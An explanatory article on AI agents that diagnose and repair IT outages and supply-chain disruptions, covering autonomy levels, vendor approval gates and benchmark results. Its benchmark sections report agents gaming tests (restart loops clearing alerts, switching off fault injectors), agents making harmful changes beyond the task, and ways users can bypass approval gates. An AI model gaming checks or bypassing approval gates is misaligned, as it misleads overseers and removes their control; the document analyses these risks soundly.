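# AI agents that repair IT and supply-chain disruptions, and the risks of letting them act alone

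## What is a self-healing system, and what do AI agents add?

A self-healing system is a computer system, or a business process that runs on computer systems, that detects and corrects its own faults with little or no human help. The idea is about twenty-five years old and comes from IT operations, where the typical fault is a crashed program or an overloaded server. Software vendors now also apply the term to supply chains, where the fault is more likely to be a late container or an empty shelf. In both fields, companies have started to use AI agents to correct faults. These agents are programs, usually built on a large language model, that read operational data, choose actions and carry them out. An agent used to end disruptions in this way is a repair agent.

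### One outage and one late pallet

Cloudflare relays and filters traffic for a large number of websites. At 11:20 UTC on 18 November 2025, its network began to fail, and visitors to its customers' sites got an error page. In *Cloudflare outage on November 18, 2025*, the company's chief executive, Matthew Prince (2025), ruled out an attack and traced the failure to a change in one database's permissions. The change made the database write extra entries to a file that Cloudflare's bot filter uses. The file doubled in size and went out to every machine in the network, where the software crashed because the file exceeded its size limit (Prince, quoted in Willison, 2025).

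Engineers call such an event an incident, meaning an unplanned interruption or degradation of a service. Ending it took six steps, which are the same in almost any repair. Someone or something has to *detect* the fault, usually from telemetry (the metrics, logs and traces that a system emits about its own state). The next step is *triage*, which means deciding whether the alert is real, how serious it is, and who should deal with it. To *diagnose* is to find the cause behind the symptoms, and Cloudflare's staff got this wrong at first. Cloudflare's status page happened to go down for an unrelated reason, which strengthened a suspicion that a huge attack was under way, according to ilert's *Postmortem Library*, a collection of incident summaries from a vendor of alerting software.

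The staff then had to *choose* and *act*, which they did more than once. They set up a bypass around one storage service, which reduced errors in the products that depend on it. This was a mitigation, an action that stops or limits the harm whether or not it removes the cause. The repair, which removes the cause, was to stop the bad file from spreading, restore an earlier good version and restart the software. The restored file was smaller, but the size limit that had made the software crash remained, and fixing that takes a change to the code. Finally, the staff had to *verify* the result. Core traffic was flowing by 14:30, and everything was back to normal by 17:06.

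Suppose a pallet of medicine is on its way from India to Greece. In SAP's *Self-healing supply chains may be closer than companies realize*, planning consultant Sachin Vijayan claims that such shipments take close to 40 days, where companies once expected seven. SAP sells planning software, and neither he nor SAP offers data for the figure. The rest of this example is invented, but the events are ordinary.

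Detection happens when the carrier's tracking feed shows no movement for four days. Triage needs data from two business systems. The ERP (enterprise resource planning) system records the company's orders, stock, production and accounts, and shows how much of the medicine is left in Greece. The CRM (customer relationship management) system records customers, their orders and salespeople's promises to them, including a delivery to a hospital next Thursday. An analytics system, which uses data from both to compute forecasts and reports, predicts that the stock will run out on Wednesday. During diagnosis, the planner finds an email from a customs broker about a missing certificate. The planner can mitigate the shortage by moving stock from a warehouse in Italy and repair the problem by sending the certificate, and will probably do both. Verification has to wait until a lorry arrives.

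The wait matters because the people or programs doing the repair never see the state of the system directly. *Large Language Models for Agentic NetOps and AIOps* (Bilal, Crowcroft and colleagues, 2026), a survey of language models in network and IT operations, describes the work as a control loop under partial observation. At time t the system is in a hidden state x(t). The operator, human or machine, gets only an observation o(t), drawn from a distribution O(o(t) | x(t)), and picks an action a(t). The next state follows a distribution P(x(t+1) | x(t), a(t)). At Cloudflare the observations were error pages, and the hidden state included a file of the wrong size. The survey covers networks and cloud services, but the notation also fits the pallet. There, observation and state can differ for days, because a stock transfer can look complete in the ERP system while the goods sit on a loading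 dock.

Outsiders can seldom follow a real supply disruption through the six steps. Reuters' *Ford F-150 truck production down for nearly a week at Michigan plant* (2026) cites a company memo that put the halt at a Detroit-area plant at nearly a week. SlashGear's *Ford Restarts F-150 Production After Legendary Dearborn Plant Was Shut Down* (2026) reports that a second plant, in Kansas City, had lost 15 shifts since the beginning of the month for lack of parts. Ford's chief executive declared the problem resolved, but the company had still not named the supplier, and it was unclear whether the part was late, faulty or never made. Prince, by contrast, had published the cause of his outage, including the size limit, by the following day. This difference in disclosure is part of why the evidence on repair is so much fuller for IT than for supply chains.

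### IBM's control loop

The plan to automate all six steps goes back to IBM. In March 2001 Paul Horn, the company's head of research, proposed in a keynote address at Harvard that computing systems should manage themselves according to goals administrators set. He called this autonomic computing, after the autonomic nervous system, which regulates heart rate and body temperature without conscious attention. (The survey by Huebscher and McCann also dates the term to 2001.) That October, IBM argued in a manifesto that the complexity of software had become the main obstacle to progress in IT.

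In *The Vision of Autonomic Computing* (2003), IBM researchers Kephart and Chess divided self-management into configuration, optimisation, healing and protection. They defined self-healing as the automatic detection, diagnosis and repair of localised software and hardware problems. Their design attaches a controller, called the autonomic manager, to a printer, a database or even a whole business. The manager repeatedly monitors, analyses, plans and executes, using a shared store of knowledge. Engineers call this the MAPE-K loop, after the initials of the four activities and "knowledge".

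Suppose the thing to manage is a web server, and the goal is that it answers requests.

- Monitor: every ten seconds the manager sends the server a test request and records the reply.
- Analyse: three requests in a row go unanswered while the neighbouring servers reply normally, so the manager classes this as a failed server and not a failed network.
- Plan: it selects a restart, the cheapest action on its list for a server that does not answer.
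- Execute: it issues the restart command.

All four activities use the knowledge, which includes the server's address, the threshold of three missed replies, and the list of permitted actions. It may also include a record that this server has already restarted twice today, in which case the plan might be to replace it. The loop then repeats, and the next test request verifies whether the repair worked.

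Kephart and Chess expected the loop to leave some repairs to people. In their main example, an accounting system installs an upgrade of five modules, and tests find faulty output in three of them. The system mitigates the problem automatically by returning to its old version at once. A diagnostic program then uses the log files to identify which of the three modules is at fault and sends a ticket to a software developer, who debugs the module. Elsewhere, they have the system check its diagnosis against known patches and alert a programmer if there are none. They were bolder about suppliers, by which they mostly meant software that provides services to other software. When a supplier breaks its contract, the customer program is to find a replacement without human intervention, possibly without diagnosing the fault.

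### Fixed rules

Most of the self-healing that runs in data centres today is simpler than IBM's vision. Kubernetes, for example, is open-source software that runs applications, packed into containers, across a group of machines. According to its documentation, it restarts containers that fail, replaces failed copies of an application, reattaches storage when a machine fails, and sends traffic only to healthy copies. These functions follow fixed rules that trigger a set action whenever a condition is met, at any hour and without human approval.

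A fixed rule covers the cases that its author foresaw. The restart rule applies to containers that crash, but Huawei Cloud's *Liveness Probes* describes a case it misses, in which a Java program leaks memory until it can make no progress but its process keeps running. Another rule, the liveness probe, addresses this by checking at intervals whether the program responds. A rule can also apply without fixing the problem. The cloud provider E2E Networks describes a container that repeatedly exits and restarts, with delays that grow to about five minutes, while the application stays broken. For some other failures, according to the Kubernetes documentation on application lifecycles, Kubernetes stops trying to heal the failed unit, deletes it and relies on other components for recovery. It does not repair faults in the application itself.

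A restart rule would not have fixed Cloudflare's outage. As long as the oversized file was on the machine, the software would have loaded it and crashed again after each restart.

For such cases, engineers fall back on runbooks, which are written or scripted procedures for known types of incident. Scripted runbooks can be long and complex, and since the 2000s engineers have added statistical machine learning to spot anomalies and group related alerts. But a runbook still covers only the types of incident that someone anticipated.

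### What a language model changes

A repair agent works in a cycle and does not need a prewritten branch for each case. The language model receives a goal and some context as text, then writes a next step, typically a command or a call to a tool (such as a function that queries a log store or creates an order). Ordinary software runs that step and returns the output to the model as text. The model then writes the next step, until the agent meets the goal or gives up.

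Zhang, Yang and colleagues (2024) reused an older title, *The Vision of Autonomic Computing*, for a paper that asks whether language models can achieve that vision. They tested the idea on a demonstration web shop that sells socks. IBM's design had separate modules for monitoring, analysis, planning and execution, while theirs has two: a planner, which is the language model, and an executor, which runs the commands. The planner still needed specific knowledge of the shop. It tended to guess the wrong label for the catalogue service and the wrong names for its metrics, so the researchers wrote such details into its instructions. *Autonomic Microservice Management via Agentic AI and MAPE-K Integration* (2025) similarly uses an agent as the manager and keeps a separate repository of data, models and policies.

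The model lets the system use text that people wrote for other people. A rule can react to a status code in a tracking feed, but it can't use a sentence about a missing certificate, like the one in the customs broker's email, unless someone wrote a parser for that sentence. An agent can read the email, look for the certificate in the document store, check the ERP system for stock elsewhere and draft a reply, even though nobody listed this combination of steps in advance. Bilal and colleagues give a similar example from IT, in which a service becomes slow after a routine software release. The agent looks up what changed and who owns it, runs a few log queries to distinguish the likely causes, and proposes switching the new feature off.

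An agent is less predictable than a fixed rule. You can list every action a restart rule will take by reading it, but an agent might take any action its tools permit, and it may handle the same task differently each time. Zhang and colleagues ran each task three times. The agent always succeeded on the simplest tasks, such as restarting a service on request, but its behaviour varied on harder ones. It set up automatic scaling in all three runs, but took 6, 11 and 4 calls to the model. When asked to bring the catalogue's response time under 300 milliseconds, it succeeded twice, and in the third run edited another service's configuration, to no effect. When asked to reduce processor use, it also succeeded twice, but in the other run it cut the service's processor allowance so far that the service stopped working.

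This was one small test installation using GPT-4 Turbo, which newer models have long surpassed, and three runs per task are too few to estimate a failure rate. Stronger models should go wrong less often. But the variation comes from the design as well as the model's weakness, because each step depends on text the model generated in the previous step and on live data that never repeat exactly.

An older concern, which Kephart and Chess raised about self-managing systems in general, is that automation reduces human error but magnifies the consequences of any error people make when they specify the goal. A goal such as "reduce processor use" doesn't specify which actions to take. The author of a fixed rule has to choose them in advance, whereas an agent's model has to choose them during the incident.

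### Four levels of autonomy

How much this matters depends on what the agent is allowed to do with its conclusions. Kephart and Chess expected automation to arrive in stages, first collecting information for administrators, then advising them, and only later making and carrying out lower-level decisions. Four levels of autonomy are enough to describe repair agents.

| Autonomy level | A server has stopped answering | A pallet is stuck in customs |
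|---|---|---|
| Read only | The agent gathers logs and recent changes and reports what it finds. | The agent reports which orders the delay endangers. |
| Propose | It recommends a restart, and an engineer carries it out. | It drafts a stock transfer, and a planner enters it in the ERP system. |
| Act after approval | It runs the restart once an engineer agrees. | It enters the transfer once a planner agrees. |
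| Act alone | It restarts the server, and engineers learn of it afterwards. | It enters the transfer, and a planner learns of it afterwards. |

Only the last row is automatic remediation, in which software carries out a mitigation or repair without a person approving the individual action. Escalation, which means handing a decision or an incident to a person, is possible at every level. Each level needs its own tools and checks. The level applies to the action more than to the agent. A company might well let an agent restart servers alone but require it to ask before it deletes anything.

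The levels describe what an agent is permitted to do, not how skilled it is, and are easy to confuse with other scales that use the same words. Zhang and colleagues, for example, rank agents by competence on five levels of autonomy, from following a simple instruction up to detecting, diagnosing and fixing a fault unaided, and place their own agent at level 3. Even an agent at their level 1 restarts live services when someone tells it to.

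In their survey, Bilal and colleagues distinguish four levels of authority: a read-only assistant, an analyst that runs diagnostic queries, a planner that may execute a limited set of changes, and a closed-loop controller. They call only the last "self-healing". Of the 13 operational systems they classified, one was a read-only assistant, seven were analysts and five were planners. They found none that demonstrated broad closed-loop control with independent assurance.

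Product literature uses the word much more loosely. SAP opens its article with a supply chain that recovers "before your planners even realized something was wrong", which would be an agent acting alone. But it also counts read-only software that explains why a product dropped out of the plan months earlier among its "self-healing capabilities", and it says skilled employees still "approve major decisions". In SiliconANGLE's *From reactive operations to autonomous infrastructure* (2026), Doug Murray, who runs the network-monitoring vendor Auvik, describes agents that can "understand and remediate issues independently", but in his examples they run approved steps and ask a person when the action is high-risk. (Only 5% of the IT professionals in his company's survey reported that AI was core to their operations.) Kubernetes restarts containers on its own without a language model, and its developers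 call that self-healing too.

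## How does an agent find and repair a fault in IT systems?

A repair agent spends most of its time reading data. At Kiro, Amazon's AI coding service, an agent investigates alarms from the systems that carry users' requests to the language models, and 96.9% of its tool calls only read data. *How We Learned to Trust an AI Agent to Triage Production Incidents* (Somarouthu, 2026), written by one of the service's developers, follows the agent through a night-time incident. Because the report comes from the agent's operator, and the agent runs on software that Kiro also ships to customers, the case probably shows the agent performing better than usual.

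### From the alarm to a diagnosis

At 2:33 on a Sunday morning, an availability alarm went off for one of the models Kiro offers. The model's answers were stalling partway through. The monitoring software opened a ticket, and a dispatcher (a program that watches the ticket queues) started an agent session to deal with it.

An alarm like this can come from a capacity shortage, a fraud attack, a bad release or bad tuning of the alarm itself. The evidence for each is in different logs, under a different account and in a different query language. The agent learns where to look from a library of 107 playbooks, plain-text runbooks that each cover one situation. It keeps only the index in its context (the text a model reads at each step) and opens a playbook when it matches the ticket. According to Somarouthu, putting every playbook into the prompt stops working at about ten playbooks, because the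 context fills up with instructions for alarms that haven't gone off.

The agent investigated in five stages, which Somarouthu labels orient, measure, classify, rule out and publish. It posted a diagnosis on the ticket 13 minutes and 35 seconds after the alarm. It reported that streams were stalling silently, that the fault was affecting customers, and that the cause was either a bug in production or capacity scaling. It had ruled out the other explanations, linked each claim to the query behind it and recommended a next step. The on-call engineer (the person whose turn it is to answer alarms) read the diagnosis and typed one sentence saying what should happen.

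The agent worked quickly, and Somarouthu points out that no human investigation would have started at that hour. But a bug and a capacity problem need different repairs, and a person had to choose between them.

The agent could not have repaired the service because its credentials for the Amazon Web Services (AWS) cloud accounts are read-only. The team can require approval for the 3.1% of tool calls that do more than read data. After a new kind of incident, the agent may draft a playbook, which engineers review.

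If the obvious queries don't settle a judgment call, the agent puts the question to models from three providers in parallel and gathers more evidence if they disagree. Even when the models agree, they may be wrong, since all three can easily make the same mistake.

A single fault can also set off many alarms, each with its own ticket and its own agent. To prevent duplicate reports, the team gave the agents a shared tracker with a conditional write, which accepts an entry only if no other agent has already made it. Ten agents working on the same fault then file one ticket with the team responsible.

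When an engineer corrects the agent, the software stores the correction and feeds it into every future session, so one bad entry can mislead every later investigation. At one point, the software accepted whatever text was pending and stored raw ticket comments as lessons. The team now checks the format of each entry and prunes the store every night.

### Queries that separate two explanations

A week before the Sunday incident, another of Kiro's new models had set off an alarm that looked like a capacity shortage across the whole model. Kiro splits its traffic among isolated copies of the serving system, called cells. The agent matched every error to its routing record by request ID and found that 96.5% of the errors came from two cells. A model-wide shortage would have spread the errors across the cells. The remaining explanation was that the cells had uneven quotas, and checking this, again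 with read-only credentials, exposed a hidden bug in a system that Kiro depends on.

The count was informative because the two explanations predict different counts. If A and B are possible causes and e is a new piece of evidence, then

P(A | e) / P(B | e) = [P(A) / P(B)] × [P(e | A) / P(e | B)]

The left side is the odds of A against B given the evidence e. The last factor is how likely e is if A is the cause, divided by how likely it is if B is. When that factor is close to 1, the evidence barely changes the odds, even if it looks alarming on a dashboard. A useful query has a result that would be likely under one explanation and unlikely under the other.

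### Why agents confuse correlation with cause

Agents are very good at running queries but less reliable at choosing the query that would distinguish between possible causes. In his March 2026 QCon London talk, *Can Claude Fix Itself?*, Palcuie gives an example of each. He is a reliability engineer at Anthropic who works to keep the company's Claude models running, and he uses Claude to investigate their outages.

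In Palcuie's good example, server errors were climbing on Claude Opus 4.5 on New Year's Eve. Claude traced them to an unhandled exception in the code that processes images. That code had been live for weeks, so Claude pulled some of the failing requests and noticed that one contained exactly 22 images. About 200 accounts had started sending exactly 22 images that night. They belonged to a batch of roughly 4,000 accounts with the same email template, and the rest had sent nothing. Claude concluded that this was fraud. Palcuie says he would have looked only at the errors and filed a bug with the API team.

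In the bad example, Claude misdiagnoses a cache failure. A language model writes its answer one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, and the servers save intermediate results in a KV cache to avoid reprocessing the whole text for every token. If they lose the cache, they have to process many prompts again, which takes computing power that nobody had set aside. On Palcuie's graphs of such incidents, requests roughly double when errors appear, and then both fall together. Every time he asks Claude what happened, it answers that request volume increased and that he should add servers. He has corrected it six or seven times. A note in its instruction file handles this one situation, but he expects the same kind of error in the other 99 situations.

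In terms of the formula, the graph has a factor close to 1. Suppose an agent starts out treating a surge in demand as four times as likely as a lost cache. Requests and errors rise together in both cases, so after looking at the graph the odds are still 4 to 1. Then it queries the cache's hit rate, the share of lookups that find saved work, and sees that it collapsed just before the errors began. If a collapse like that has a 90% chance of showing up after a lost cache and a 5% chance in an ordinary surge, the odds become 4 × 0.05/0.90, or about 0.22. That is 4.5 to 1 in favour of the lost cache. (I.e., one well-chosen query reverses the verdict. The numbers are invented.)

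The agent doesn't make that query partly because telemetry records only which events happened together, so someone has to infer the causes. Another reason is that Palcuie has seen this outage many times, whereas the model has little information about the system beyond what people wrote down, and "more visitors, so more errors" is probably the most common explanation in the material on outages it was trained on. He finds that Claude also jumps to conclusions when it drafts post-incident reports, settling on one root cause when the engineers know of several contributing factors. A stronger model may well do this less often, but it will still lack the unwritten history.

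An agent can make the same mistake with recent changes. Many outages follow a release or a configuration edit, so it makes sense to ask early on what changed, and Palcuie's team keeps a curated list of big changes across the company for Claude to search. But in a company that releases software all day, something has nearly always changed just before an incident. When Claude says it has found the root cause, Palcuie treats its answer as a few possible causes that still need checking.

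Software vendors try to supply the missing structure. IBM's monitoring product, Instana, keeps a graph of which services call or run on which others. Its investigation feature collects changes made around the start of the incident, for example from 60 minutes before to 20 minutes after. It then takes the model through the graph one component at a time, and the model classifies each as a root cause, a symptom or inconclusive. In IBM's example, the alert comes from a payment-processing service, but the fault is a misconfigured connection pool in the payment gateway it depends on.

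A graph like this helps rule out coincidences between components that have no path between them, because a fault needs a path to travel along. It can't rule out coincidences between connected components, and an agent can't use it to trace a fault to a lost cache if the cache isn't in the graph. Bilal and colleagues note that dependency graphs and causal methods were used to locate faults before language models were, with less computing and in a form people could inspect. They ask how agents can complement these methods without masking them.

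### Choosing an action and checking the result

Bilal and colleagues find comparatively strong evidence for reading and diagnosis, but much less complete evidence for changing configurations or executing repairs. Most of the repair actions are old and simple, and the difficulty is matching them to the cause. High memory use might call for a restart if a program is leaking memory, or for more capacity if the load is real. Microsoft's *Execute mitigations* describes an agent that is supposed to choose between these actions using evidence about the cause.

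A *restart* stops a program and starts it again, which clears whatever had built up in memory. In a case Microsoft demonstrates, stale connections pile up on a database server until new requests queue or fail, and a restart clears them. Restarting is the wrong choice when the cause would survive it, as Cloudflare's oversized file would have. A restart also interrupts service, may erase evidence held only in memory, and empties any cache the program kept there.

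A *rollback* returns software or settings to an earlier version. It suits incidents caused by a recent change, and people can often do it before they understand the bug. It won't help if something else caused the incident, and it is dangerous if the new version has already rewritten stored data in a form the old one can't read.

*Scaling out* means adding servers, which helps when demand has outgrown the existing ones. It would not restore Palcuie's lost cache, and it can make the problem worse when the bottleneck is a shared database, because each added server opens more connections to it.

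A *traffic shift* sends requests away from the failing part of the system. When errors are concentrated in two cells, as at Kiro, moving users to the other cells would be a reasonable mitigation while someone looks for the bug. A shift doesn't help when every location has the same fault, and it overloads the healthy locations if they lack room for the extra requests.

Last, a *configuration patch* changes a setting such as a network route, a quota or a size limit. Patches cover the most cases but are the hardest to judge in advance, because an agent may write an untested patch for a single incident, while a restart is the same action every time. A patch is the wrong choice when the diagnosis is uncertain. Zhang and colleagues' agent, for example, edited the configuration of a service unrelated to the slow one.

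After any action, the agent has to check whether the service has recovered. AWS claims that its agent's mitigation plans include steps to check that the fix worked and to undo it if necessary. The agent should check whether the measurement that raised the alarm is back to normal, and also send a test request of the kind users send. A normal measurement can be misleading. For example, restarting a service lowers its memory use even if a memory leak remains, so the agent has to keep watching for as long as the leak took to cause trouble the first time.

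Checking the system after an action also gives better evidence about the cause than any graph from before it. If errors stop when an engineer reverses one change and leaves everything else alone, that change was probably responsible, although the incident could have ended by itself at the same moment. Palcuie therefore advises rolling back when that is easy and seeing whether the errors fall. This method only works for actions that are easy to try and undo, which is one reason vendors treat some actions differently from others.

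### What AWS and Microsoft let their agents do

Bilal and colleagues describe the authority of an agent at level k as A_k = (T_k^read, T_k^write, G_k). T_k^read and T_k^write are the tools it can use to read and change things, and G_k is the set of gates it can't bypass, such as approvals and automatic checks. Kiro's agent has almost no gates. The repair agents that AWS and Microsoft sell can both change live systems, and differ mainly in their gates.

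| Type of action | AWS DevOps Agent | Azure SRE Agent, Review mode | Azure SRE Agent, Autonomous mode |
|---|---|---|---|
| Query logs, metrics and settings | Alone | Alone | Alone |
| Change a resource | After approval, if the action is on AWS's list | After approval | Alone |
| Delete a resource | Never | After approval, unless the customer forbids it | Alone, unless the customer forbids it |

AWS DevOps Agent automatically starts an investigation when a ticket or monitoring alert comes in, then proposes a cause and a mitigation plan (AWS, *Working with DevOps Agent*). AWS long advised customers to give the agent read-only permissions. The agent gained the ability to make changes on 25 August 2026, and three days later Takayama (2026), an engineer writing on the blog of the Japanese company Classmethod, published a trial titled *I tried executing a mitigation plan using resource change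 operations*.

Customers have to turn on the new feature and give the agent a role, which is a set of permissions. The ready-made role allows almost everything except managing identities and credentials. But the role only sets the most that the agent can be permitted to do. AWS's *AIDevOpsAgentActionsPolicy* (2026) describes its purpose as "operator-approved mutations", and a person has to approve every change. If the approved operation is on a list that AWS maintains, the agent then receives temporary credentials for that operation alone. The agent refuses to delete resources or change the boundaries on its own permissions, even if the role allows it and the operator approves.

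Takayama tested the agent on two prepared faults. In the first, he removed the rule that let an application connect to its database. The agent produced a plan to restore the rule but could not carry it out, because that operation was not on the list. The second fault was a missing network route. The agent asked for approval, Takayama pressed the button, and the agent added the route, which brought the application back. This is one person's test of a vendor's demonstration scenario, so it is weak evidence about real outages, but it covers one fault from investigation to verified recovery.

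A company can build a similar gate itself. LegalZoom, which sells legal services online, doesn't let its agent's model see any tool that writes data. To change data, the model can only call a tool that proposes the change. A person approves the proposal in the chat program Slack, and separate software applies it. LegalZoom reasons that prompt instructions are not a security boundary, because a model with a write tool can use it whatever the prompt says.

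Microsoft's *Run Modes* describes two settings that customers can choose between for Azure SRE (site reliability engineering) Agent, which works on Microsoft's Azure cloud. In Review mode the agent changes Azure infrastructure only after an administrator approves, and in Autonomous mode it acts alone. Microsoft recommends Review for production incidents, and new agents start in that mode. However, an incident response plan, which tells the agent how to handle a type of incident, defaults to Autonomous. A customer who accepts both defaults therefore gets an agent that acts alone on the incidents the plan covers, despite Microsoft's recommendation for production.

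In both modes, permissions separately limit what the agent can do. If the agent's own account has read-only access, Microsoft has it ask an administrator to let it use their permissions for the specific operation, even when it is running autonomously.

Review mode also covers less than its name suggests. It stops changes to infrastructure, but the agent can still send emails or post messages in Teams without asking. To control those, customers write rules that allow, ask about or deny particular tools. Microsoft's *Tool access policies* sets out how the rules combine, with some results that an administrator might not expect:

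- An "ask" rule makes the agent wait in Review mode, but in Autonomous mode the software approves the request automatically.
- Any user can add an "allow" rule for a single conversation, and the tool then runs without approval even in Review mode. Only administrators can press the approve button, so this gives other users a way around it.
- A global "deny" rule beats every "allow" rule, but a hook (a script that an administrator writes to check tool calls) can override it.

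In Bilal and colleagues' terms, the first two are gates that someone can bypass, if not the agent itself.

Microsoft suggests watching the agent's proposals for two to four weeks and then switching to Autonomous for the ones you always approve, which at least ties autonomy to a record of good proposals. Microsoft's *Track incident value* gives advice that is harder to defend. If the dashboard shows a consistently low success rate for a response plan, it recommends adjusting the plan's instructions "or increase its autonomy level". More autonomy would help if the plan is failing because nobody approves its actions in time, but if the agent keeps getting the diagnosis wrong, it would remove the person who might have caught the mistake.

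## How often do IT repair agents succeed?

Most of the evidence comes from benchmarks, in which researchers deliberately break a test system, give an agent access to it and check the system's final state. In the most detailed of these tests, the best agent of early 2026 found the cause and ended the failure in about 61% of runs. Newer models do better on other tests, but even the best fail in 22% to 36% of attempts. Nearly all the figures for real outages come from the companies that built the agents.

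### Ninety broken systems

*SREGym* (Clark, Su and colleagues, 2026) tests agents on 90 problems in live Kubernetes systems. Each problem starts an application, such as a hotel-booking site, sends it simulated traffic and introduces a fault, which might be a wrong port number, a missing setting or a failing disk. The agent can query metrics, logs and traces, and it can run any Kubernetes command, including those that change or delete things, without anyone's approval.

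The agent makes two submissions in each run. The first is a diagnosis, which a separate language model grades against the known cause by answering nine yes-or-no questions. These cover whether the diagnosis correctly identifies the component, the kind of fault and the extent of the damage. A diagnosis needs seven of the nine points to pass. A human expert graded 100 diagnoses and agreed with the model on 95% of them.

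Later the agent reports that the repair is finished. Software then checks whether the fault is gone and the system is healthy again, for example by measuring how many user requests succeed. The agent never learns whether its diagnosis was right. A run that passes both checks is an end-to-end success.

Clark and colleagues tested Stratus, an agent that several of them had built for this kind of work, and two general coding agents, Anthropic's Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex. Each combination of agent and model attempted every problem three times, for 270 runs in all. They then repeated the whole test with noise, meaning brief disturbances unrelated to the fault, such as a container restart or a slow network link. Two of these began every five minutes.

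| Agent and model | Correct diagnosis | Successful mitigation | Both in the same run | Both, with noise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code, Sonnet 4.6 | 72.6% | 75.6% | 60.7% | 53.7% |
| Stratus, Sonnet 4.6 | 61.5% | 78.5% | 54.8% | 39.6% |
| Codex, GPT-5.4 | 70.0% | 63.7% | 53.3% | 45.9% |
| Stratus, Kimi K2.5 | 40.4% | 40.4% | 27.4% | 26.7% |

The lowest diagnosis rate in either version of the test was 38.1%, for Stratus with Kimi K2.5 under noise. Stratus's end-to-end success rate was about twice as high with Sonnet 4.6 as with Kimi K2.5, so the result for one combination of agent and model is weak evidence about AI agents in general.

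Noise made every combination worse at diagnosis, but its effect on mitigation varied. Claude Code stayed at about 76%, while Stratus with Sonnet 4.6 fell from 78.5% to 61.1% and often hit its 30-minute limit. Real production systems have more kinds of disturbance than this test system, including odd traffic patterns and slow leaks, so the results with noise are probably the better guide.

Clark and colleagues read the runs and found that agents tend to accept the first plausible anomaly as the cause. In one problem, a web shop's front end lacked a setting it needed to send requests, but Stratus and Claude Code never inspected the front end in any run. Stratus raised a low memory limit on another service, which did not fix the shop, and Claude Code blamed the software that records traces.

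In another problem, a database had an invalid password, so a service that depended on it couldn't log in and kept crashing. The agents often blamed a memory shortage, although they had seen that the network connection worked and only the login failed. One agent mentioned the password command several times and still blamed memory. As in Palcuie's cache example, the low memory limit they cited as evidence would have been there under either explanation.

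### Thirteen unfamiliar failures

The 90 problems vary in difficulty. Clark and colleagues took 34 from two older benchmarks, AIOpsLab and ITBench, and wrote 43 similar ones. The remaining 13 involve faults or failure patterns new to this kind of test, including hardware faults and metastable failures. A metastable failure is an overload that sustains itself after its trigger has passed, for example because programs keep resending requests that timed out.

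Without noise, Stratus with Sonnet 4.6 had an end-to-end success rate of 63.7% on the 34 older problems and 17.9% on the 13 new ones. The rate dropped from 60.8% to 28.2% for Claude Code and from 57.8% to 15.4% for Codex.

In one problem the agents misdiagnosed, the researchers made a disk return occasional read errors, and the databases on that machine crashed with an explicit input/output error. In nine runs by three agents, no diagnosis scored above 0.22 out of 1. The agents blamed dropped connections, heavy use or the application's failure to handle the error. None suggested checking the disk, which is a standard step for a human engineer.

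Metastable failures were hard for a different reason. A bad setting and a shortage of resources cause them together, and the shortage produces no error message. No agent identified both causes. In one run, the bad setting made programs clean up their memory far too often. The agent noticed a 300-millisecond gap between two services, concluded that someone had added a delay to the network, and proposed fixes for a network rule that did not exist.

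Each combination had only 39 runs on the new problems, three for each of the 13 problems, and the three runs on a problem are hardly independent. Claude Code succeeded in 11 of these runs (28.2%) without noise and 19 (48.7%) with it. Unrelated disturbances shouldn't make a fault easier to find, so this improvement is probably chance. But if chance can move the result by 20 points, the 28.2% is also uncertain, and with noise Claude Code did nearly as well on the new problems as on the old ones (52.0%). The other three combinations did worse on the new problems both with and without noise, so I would trust the direction of the gap between old and new problems more than its size.

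### Repairs that follow a wrong diagnosis

Stratus with Sonnet 4.6 repaired more failures than it diagnosed. If D is a correct diagnosis and M a successful mitigation, its rate without noise breaks down as

P(M) = P(D) × P(M | D) + P(not D) × P(M | not D)
= 0.615 × 0.892 + 0.385 × 0.615
= 0.549 + 0.237, or about 0.785

(The two values of 0.615 are a coincidence.) About 30% of its successful mitigations followed a wrong diagnosis (0.237 / 0.785). The same calculation gives 32% for Stratus with Kimi K2.5, 20% for Claude Code and 16% for Codex.

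Clark and colleagues found two ways in which agents repair faults they have misdiagnosed. Sometimes the agent recognises a symptom and applies the usual remedy, which works even though the agent has misunderstood the cause. In other runs it acts, sees that the failure persists, and tries a new explanation. Stratus with Sonnet 4.6 averaged 3.82 attempts after a wrong diagnosis and 1.88 after a correct one. A mechanism that undoes each failed attempt before the next helps it to retry. An agent that retries may well understand the fault by the end, but the test grades only the diagnosis it submitted at the start. The 30% is therefore an upper limit on Stratus's repairs without understanding.

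An agent can safely try fixes until one works on a test system, but in production every wrong try is a false remediation, an executed action that fails to repair the incident or makes it worse. *Where LLM Agents Get Stuck Debugging Databases* (2026) covers eight real incidents that an agent worked on over ten days, most of them in the part of a dispatch system that locks and updates records. The agent eventually got every cause right, but it often announced a cause, released a fix and then withdrew it along the way, and the team shipped two to four production releases on every incident day. In one incident that went better, measurements refuted six explanations before anyone changed anything, and the repair was to raise one setting from five to eight.

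The larger problem with a repair that nobody understands is that the failure may come back. SREGym checks that the fault is gone at the end of a run, but not whether it returns later. Suppose an agent adds a missing setting to a running service without noticing that the deployment file also lacks it. The service recovers, but the next release removes the setting and the failure returns.

In the metastable problems, agents sometimes restored the service by correcting the bad setting and restarting the programs, but they almost never found the resource shortage that had made the system vulnerable. If that shortage remains, another trigger can start the same kind of overload.

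A correct diagnosis doesn't guarantee a repair. In SREGym, 68% to 89% of correct diagnoses led to a successful mitigation, depending on the agent, the model and the noise. *Incident-Arena* (Fu, Drabla and colleagues, 2026) cites a test called R2Act, in which 39.5% to 62.0% of correctly diagnosed incidents still received an invalid recovery action. It also cites Cloud-OpsBench, where agents named the right cause with an accuracy of 0.76 but scored only 0.38 on whether they had evidence for it, which suggests that some correct diagnoses were lucky guesses.

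### How a restart loop passes a test

A success rate also depends on the test's definition of success. AIOpsLab and ITBench, both from 2025, were the first widely used benchmarks to let agents repair live systems. According to Fu and colleagues, a mitigation passes in AIOpsLab if every service is up afterwards, and in ITBench if the alert clears.

Neither condition requires the fault to be fixed. Clark and colleagues report that a simple loop that keeps restarting containers, without reading logs or using a model, can pass 8 of 18 ITBench mitigation problems (44%), because the restarts clear the alert but leave the defect in place. An agent's score on those problems therefore means little unless it is compared with the loop's.

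In both older benchmarks, an agent can also tamper with the test, because the program that injects the fault runs as a visible part of the system and the agent can switch it off. In 6 of 36 ITBench scenarios, switching off the injector is more or less the only repair, since the test creates a symptom, such as dropped network packets, with no underlying defect. SREGym hides its injectors from the agent and checks the state of the system instead of the alert. Some of SREGym's designers had worked on AIOpsLab and ITBench, so much of this is criticism of their own earlier work.

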